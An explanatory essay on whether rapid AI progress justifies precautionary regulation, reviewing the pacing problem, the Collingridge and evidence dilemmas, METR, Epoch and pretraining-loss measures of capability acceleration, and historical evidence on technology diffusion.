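# How the speed of AI progress changes the case for precautionary governance

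## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

Precautionary governance means restricting an activity, or attaching conditions to it, before anyone has proven that it causes harm, because waiting for proof could allow harm. Drug regulators, for example, require a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Over the past few years, some researchers, company executives and politicians have argued that governments should treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly, often citing the speed of AI progress. AI systems improve from month to month, while a law takes years, so they argue that a government that waits for complete evidence will act too late.

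Critics mostly accept that the technology is improving quickly, but argue that its effects on work, public services and daily life arrive much more slowly, so institutions will have time to adjust, as they did with electricity and computers. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "the speed of AI".

### The tsunami and the wave

The best-known image of rapid AI progress is a tsunami, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in an interview with the podcaster Nikhil Kamath (The Singju Post, 2026). Asked whether his outlook had changed, Amodei said that technical work on controlling AI had gone a little better than he expected and public awareness a little worse. He said that models were close to human-level intelligence and society had not noticed. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us", he said, while people explain it away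 as "a trick of the light".

Fortune (2026) presented the line as a statement that AI progress was "about to skyrocket". In the transcript, Amodei is mostly complaining that the public has not grasped the risks and that governments therefore have not acted on them. Earlier in the same interview, Amodei backed "doesn't-slow-down-the-technology" regulation and gave as an example SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to show what safety tests they have run. By September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* had Amodei calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Amodei may have shifted partly because of a revised view of the pace, since CBS titled its video with Amodei's admission of not having appreciated how fast AI would progress. Still, Amodei believed in very fast progress both times, and used it to support light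 regulation the first time and a slowdown the second. The columnist Peggy Noonan gave a good illustration of the difficulty of choosing a response in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, where she imagined people on a beach asking "Should we run? Which way?"

The opposing view is that AI capability may grow quickly, but its effects build only as fast as organisations change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sum this up by calling AI a "normal technology". Much of the support for this view comes from economists. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, that AI use is so far "wide but shallow". Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a survey in which economists expected strong AI progress but no major departure from existing economic trends,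 partly because steam power, electricity and computers all took so long to show their full effect. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports MIT research that likens the change to a rising tide.

The economists who briefed Warsh also warned that white-collar workers may face a "China shock", a reference to the concentrated job losses that followed the surge of Chinese imports into the United States. ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists signed an open letter in July 2026 arguing that institutions "must act now" because AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".

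*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute, quantifies the gap between the two pictures. Its model estimates how an assumed path of AI capability would affect the US economy by 2030, so the results are scenarios rather than forecasts. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A government preparing for the modest scenario would take almost none of the measures that the extreme one calls for.

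### Three names for the difficulty of acting in time

Lawyers call the mismatch between technology and law the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that it occurs when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. His example is nanotechnology. In the mid-2000s, some participants in the debates insisted that only binding law could govern it, but fifteen years later the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

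Some lag between technology and law is normal and even useful. Srivathsan Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, points out that regulators often wait on purpose, because a technology may fail or change shape, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable. Showing that the law is behind is therefore not enough to show that something is wrong. Marchant's own remedy is "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that no court directly enforces. A person can therefore take the pacing problem very seriously and still not want early restrictions.

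The older *Collingridge dilemma* explains why waiting makes a technology harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can steer a technology easily while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In his words, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects show up only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and organise their lives around it. Those same steps make it hard to change. Knowledge and entrenchment therefore grow together, and the best time to regulate is somewhere in the middle, when regulators know enough and change is still practical. Rapid spread shortens that middle period. For open-weight models,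 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, there may be hardly any middle period, because the developer cannot recall the model after release.

The newest of the terms, the *evidence dilemma*, comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The phrase appears in the first edition (2025). In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if scientists studied a technology perfectly, because some effects have not happened yet. The evidence dilemma also covers existing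 harms and capabilities that outsiders cannot see, for example because a company keeps its test results private.

The lack of evidence is partly curable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes mechanisms that generate evidence continually. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and argues that a strict demand for evidence before any action can make evidence harder to gather. This seems right at least for rules that make companies disclose their test results, since such a rule is itself a government action, and lawmakers who want to see the results before passing it will not get them.

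Under the *precautionary principle*, the best-known rule for such situations, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm. The principle has stronger and weaker versions, and many critics.

### Four speeds, and fast versus accelerating

"AI is moving fast" can refer to four processes. The first is the invention of capabilities, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The second is turning a capability into a product that ordinary people can buy and operate. The third is diffusion, the spread of AI use through firms, public bodies and daily life. The fourth is institutional response, which has its own speed and runs from noticing a danger to having a measure that works.

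People who confuse slow diffusion with slow product development get the history wrong. Tractors spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s and took about two more decades to reach the Corn Belt, as Will Rinehart (2026) recounts from Daniel Gross's study of census data. A good share of that delay came from the limits of early tractors, not simply from farmers' reluctance. Early tractors suited a narrow range of jobs, and wider adoption depended on more general machines such as the Farmall.

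In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei also separates capability from diffusion. He describes capability as following one fast exponential and diffusion as following another, downstream of the first. As evidence he cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew roughly tenfold a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. That figure measures only what customers spend with one company, so it doesn't show how deeply they have changed their work. Large firms still adopt new tools many months after start-ups do, because the tools must first pass legal review and then security and compliance checks.

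Patel was not convinced, and called diffusion "cope". Patel argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's entire files in minutes, and companies take on new employees all the time. If they are not taking on AI, perhaps it cannot yet do the job. Amodei replied that Claude Code, a programming tool, is as easy for a developer at a big company to set up as for one at a start-up, yet big companies still adopt it later. That example shows that some of the delay is organisational, but not how much, so slow uptake can still be evidence about the models as well as the firms.

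Distinguishing the speed of capability progress from the speed of adoption resolves some apparent contradictions. The economists' open letter is about what AI may be able to do within ten years, and the "wide but shallow" remark is about what firms do with it now, so both can be true. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the sharp divergence between forecasts of AI's effect on jobs to factors including capability progress, diffusion, and how well firms and workers adapt.

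Fast progress is also different from accelerating progress. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months. As long as *d* stays the same, progress is fast but steady, even though each doubling adds more than the last. Acceleration means that *d* is shrinking. A listener can't tell from the word "exponential" which of the two a speaker means.

The difference matters to a legislature. Suppose a law takes two years to prepare and AI capability initially doubles in six months. At a steady rate, capability doubles four times before the law is ready, a sixteenfold increase that the drafters could have planned for. If each doubling instead takes a fifth less time than the one before, capability doubles seven times and increases 128-fold. Drafters who assumed the initial rate would continue would underestimate the increase by a factor of eight. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible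 that progress until 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### The argument in five premises

*The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is an early and fairly complete version of the argument from speed. They noted that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, and that Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. European rules for internet platforms, by contrast, had taken ten years or more. They concluded that, since some harms might be irreversible, governance should prevent them, and developers should bear the burden of proving their systems safe. They said less about whether early rules would work, and mainly listed qualities that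 good rules should have.

The full argument has five premises. Readers can test them in the order below, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can call a two-year response slow without knowing how soon the harm would come. Each premise comes with a case in which it fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

1. Capability is growing fast or accelerating. If developers ran short of data or energy and progress stalled, a law drafted for this year's models would still fit the models in use when it took effect. Legislators could take their usual time.
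2. Harm can follow a new capability with little delay. Mass unemployment among office workers could not, if thousands of firms first had to buy AI, approve it and reorganise around it. Governments would see the early stages. (A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to wait for any firm to adopt anything.)
3. Institutions take longer to respond than that delay. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues report that they added safeguards before release. Nobody had to pass a law first. If such safeguards work, which is uncertain, a slow legislature matters less, although the companies that had written their plans in advance were already practising a mild form of precaution.
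4. The harm would be severe or hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. That is bad, but a company that runs such a model on its own servers can withdraw it once the problem comes to light, and for many errors of this kind correction afterwards is enough.
5. Acting early would do more good than damage. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve models by spending computation when the model answers, after training has ended. An early rule of this type could burden the wrong models and miss the dangerous ones.

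Rejecting a premise of the argument from speed defeats that argument but not other arguments for precaution. For example, if an existing model could already do something catastrophic, there would be a case for restricting it even if progress stopped tomorrow.

The premises also have to be true of the same danger. An argument can easily combine the growth rate from software tests, the short delay from cyberattacks and the severity from biological weapons, and be frightening without applying to any particular danger. If the argument is made separately for each danger, it may well succeed for cyberattacks and fail for office jobs, in which case the tsunami and the wave are fair descriptions of different things.

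## Measuring how fast AI capability is growing

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have built their own measures to tell whether it is growing steadily or accelerating. The three that matter most in late 2026 give different results. By one, Anthropic has improved its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. By another, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began improving its models seven times as fast in early 2026. The third is now hard to use because its tasks are becoming too easy for the best models.

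### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the best-known measure of AI capability in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent.

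A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for an hour (it may finish in minutes) or that it can be trusted with hour-long jobs. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of 14 and a half hours at a 50 percent success rate, but about one hour at 80 percent.

In 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, rising from about two seconds for GPT-2 to five minutes for GPT-4 and longer for later models. That is a little over a threefold increase each year. In January 2026, METR updated its estimates, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The commentary predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement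 learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Once that stage took up a large share of all computing, it could no longer grow faster than the total.

Very capable models are hard to measure with this method. To place a model at 14 hours, researchers need plenty of tasks longer than that and people to do them. Timing one expert on a two-week task costs two weeks of that expert's pay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the group measures some models late and skips others because it lacks capacity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update on the skills that matter for AI research, concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A flat stretch in the horizon data would now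 be weak evidence of a slowdown, since a shortage of long tasks could just as well cause it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, builds it from the scores that models get on many different benchmarks, which are standard tests. The statistics come from educational testing. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another, *s*, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

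score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50 percent. If *s* is 1, a model one unit better should get 73 percent, and a model two units better 88 percent. Not every model has to take every test. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of benchmarks, so an easy test from 2021 and a hard one from 2026 end up on the same scale as long as enough models link them.

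Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like IQ points, ECI points have no meaning outside that comparison. Anyone who says that progress "doubled" on the ECI is assuming that a step from 155 to 160 is as large as one from 125 to 130, which nobody can check directly.

With that assumption, the index shows a clear change. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. That rise has been linear, so in the terms of the previous section, progress accelerated once and has since been fast but steady. The data, which Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, show no sign of a second acceleration over the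 summer. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162 in June, and no model through mid-August beat it, although the trend line had by then reached 164. That two-point shortfall is well within the margin of error, and the data don't include the autumn's releases.

Epoch AI chose September 2024 as the dividing line because of the change in technology. When it searched the data for a break, it found a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Its April 2026 report compared four measures of capability, and the fourth, which Epoch AI built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the 2024 speed-up may have been largest on the kinds of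 task they did train for.

### Pretraining loss

The third measure is *pretraining loss*, which does not use tests. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Researchers give the model text it has never seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so those two models would have perplexities of 2 and 4, as if they were choosing at random among two or four options.

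One advantage of loss is that nobody has to keep writing harder tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed using them to set common limits.

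OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, and the results show the most dramatic acceleration in any public data on AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. From 2022 to early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, which means perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, the logarithm fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, and perplexity fell by about 14 percent a year.

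Standard scaling laws gave reason to expect a slowdown. Under these laws, loss follows a formula like *L* = *E* + *A*/*Cᵃ*, where *C* is training computation, *E* is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and *A* and *a* are constants. If a company multiplies *C* by the same factor every year, the gap between *L* and *E* shrinks by the same percentage every year, so loss falls by a smaller amount each time. OpenAI's curve showed progress speeding up instead, so something beyond a steady increase in computation must have changed.

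Sevenfold progress in prediction does not mean sevenfold progress in capability, however. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it excludes any gains from that stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a gap that would take more than three years to cover at the old ECI rate of 6 points a year.

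The data may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its 2024 models would look worse than they were. That could have flattened the early part of the curve and inflated the ratio of seven, but it could not have produced a fall that began in 2026.

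### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All the ECI figures above come from publicly available models. Companies also have unreleased models, and any speed-up would show there first. This is why METR's assessment of Anthropic attracted so much attention when it appeared on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes these arrangements and gives the main figures.

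METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It stressed that the uncertainty is high and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which covers released and unreleased models. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the analysts' choices, such as which models to include. Under alternative choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

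The ratio of the new rate to the old one is the number of years of earlier progress that now fit into one year. At 1.9, Anthropic makes almost two years of earlier progress in a year. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the company seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If a legislature takes two years to pass a bill, then at this ratio the models at the end are ahead of those at the start by 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, with an interval of 3 to 5.6 years.

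The same division works for the other yardsticks.

| Measure | Models covered | Comparison | Years of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Best public model from any developer | Before reasoning models, and since September 2024 | 2.3 |
| AECI (METR) | Anthropic, including unreleased models | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.9 |
| AECI (METR) | All developers | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.4 |
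| Pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | OpenAI | Before February 2026, and since | 7.1 |

When METR counted the models of all developers (third row), the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the later rise only corrected that error. In that case 1.4 is probably the better guide. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading and favour 1.9. Under either explanation, a government writing rules for the whole industry should start from 1.4 and treat 1.9 as an estimate of what one leading company can do.

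METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the early acceleration in late 2025. It found no bottleneck in computing power or data that would stop the pace from rising further, which matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make the acceleration compound.

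Most of the evidence behind these judgments is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. According to Chan and Huamani, METR's team had some internal disagreements.

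Outsiders can examine the AECI estimate, but METR relied more on other evidence. A reader who trusts METR would put the speed-up near 2, while the public evidence alone gives a range that starts at 1.1.

### How much of the research AI does

If AI is causing the acceleration, it must be doing much of the research. METR's report, as Chan and Huamani quote it, concluded that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the core of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's model Claude leads its research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. For OpenAI, the commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's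 Shortform*, reads from one of the company's graphs that spending on AI per researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 a day at the 90th percentile. This spending indicates how heavily the researchers use AI but doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

Even a reliable figure for AI's share of the work would not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI did a quarter of a company's research and this part took staff no time. They could then finish the rest in three quarters of the original time, a speed-up of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. For a speed-up of 1.9, AI would have to take over almost half of the work or make people considerably faster at the work they still lead.

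The volume of code is an even looser guide. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure is still informative. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because people tend to use far more of something once it is nearly free.

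### Other explanations for the break

A sudden bend in a curve can have ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests that the bend in OpenAI's loss figures came from a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements they could not yet use. Around March 2026, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Unused computing power allowed further steps soon afterwards. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

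The backlog explanation fits the timing well. It also fits the flat part of the curve, since Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If some of the 2026 gains belong to the two years before, it makes sense to average over the whole period. Nine months at 0.156 a year and two years at 0.022 average about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate instead of seven. That would still be an acceleration, but the rate from those nine months would be a poor basis for extrapolation, because a backlog can only run out once.

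In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. The post argues that the ECI's slope doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first and then led the field for a while. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but their slope suddenly doubled in late 2025, with a roughly straight line on either side. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much, and nostalgebraist suggests that the second may simply be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

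This is the best sceptical argument, and METR partly agrees with it, since it also suspects non-AI causes in late 2025. They disagree about what has happened since. The argument from reinforcement learning also can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, because loss excludes that stage of training, so a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each company. Both explanations are believable, but METR's explanation, that AI has begun to speed up research, could cover both companies with a single cause.

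In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of models larger than its previous top line, Opus. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above its earlier AECI trend, about five months ahead of schedule, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above. That looks more like a jump to a bigger model than a faster rate of improvement. But when dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay tentatively thinks the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2.

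The case is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step at Mythos and no change in the rate, but says that the internal models rule this out. dprkay lists other possibilities, including noise and faster hiring. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mention faster hiring, and another favours an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

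Loss and the benchmark indices can also show different trends for the same company. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in February 2026, but its benchmark scores did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason, which METR published on 5 December. It is that models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the tokens they write while working on a problem. A benchmark score would then depend on both how good the underlying model is and how much it gains from thinking at length, but loss reflects only the first. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

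The next year of data should help show which explanation is right. If the gain was a one-off, Anthropic's scores would keep rising in a straight line at about their present rate, which dprkay estimates at 29 AECI points a year. If AI is speeding up its own development, that rate should keep increasing, and the growth in OpenAI's benchmark scores should accelerate a second time.

### Which way forecasters have erred

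The measurements remain uncertain, but past forecasts suggest that underestimating AI progress is a likelier mistake than overestimating it. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Estimates from the benchmark data have also risen. The system card (a document describing a model and its test results) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave a speed-up of about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

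These misses concern one year and one surprise, and Mowshowitz had already come to expect an acceleration of this kind, so they do not show that the next forecasts will also be too low. But they are a reason not to treat the slow end of a range as the safe or sober choice. Someone planning with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has no good reason to pick 1.3.

### Checks on a claim of acceleration

A total can accelerate even when none of its parts do, so it helps to check whether a figure for AI growth describes one developer or all of them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the combined rate rose mainly because Anthropic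 became a larger part of the total. The frontier of AI capability can accelerate in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

The test may also have changed between two measurements. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of nine minutes on METR's original tasks and four minutes on the revised set. Combining the old figure for 2023 with a new one for 2026 would give a growth rate that is not correct for either set of tasks. The start and end points of a trend have to come from the same version of a test or, for an index such as the ECI, from the same calculation.

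Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can make progress seem to stop. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, was for years the standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent with GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2 percent by 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. MMLU scores levelled off in the same years that progress more than doubled its pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. Combining tests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers design new benchmarks around what current models fail at, and dprkay suggests that this could make an index's growth look closer to linear even if real capability were accelerating.

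Figures from a company need the most care, because it may have reasons to overstate or understate its progress. Investors reward fast progress, but a company that has promised stricter safeguards once its research speeds up enough has a reason to report less. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

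Small errors can matter too. In a spring review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk even without this error, because it was so small and its questions were so coarse. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

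## Measuring how fast AI spreads through work and daily life

Most people feel the effects of a better AI model only once firms, schools and hospitals put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who popularised the phrase "normal technology", expect this adoption to take decades, even if laboratory progress speeds up further. Surveys show that the amount of work people do with AI is changing much more slowly than the number of users, which already exceeds a billion and seems to contradict that forecast.

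### Why the normal-technology thesis expects decades

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

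In their account, AI changes an economy in four steps: invention, innovation (product development), adoption by people and firms, and adaptation by organisations, professions and laws. The last two are stages of diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion.

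Each step between developing a model and using it widely limits how fast AI can spread. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. Preparing a court filing takes judgment that is much harder to test. To build a useful product, a company also needs knowledge that people in a trade have never written down, and it may have to gather this separately in each sector or even each firm. Users then need time to change their habits.

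The last step is the least predictable, because many parties have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

Suppose the four steps take 2, 2, 5 and 15 years. A laboratory that works ten times as fast cuts the total from 24 years to just over 22. This is why the authors care so little about the speed of research, and why they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. To count against the thesis, a breakthrough would have to shorten the later steps too.

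They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself and improving from the results. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the process took over two decades because developers had to make each stage safe before expanding it.

The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

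### Electric motors and measured lags

The main historical evidence comes from economist Paul David's study of how American factories took up electricity, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). For nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station in 1882, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to retrain workers and give them more autonomy.

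Some of that delay has no close counterpart in AI. Factory owners with serviceable steam plants waited for them to wear out before building new ones, but an office can adopt a chatbot without putting up a new building. Its old software, approval rules and job descriptions may be just as hard to replace, but nobody has shown that they last as long as a factory.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The 45 years is how long a technology took to arrive in a country, though people sometimes cite it as the time AI will need. AI chatbots arrived in most countries within months. David's delay came after arrival, between the first motor in a factory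 and the redesign of the factory.

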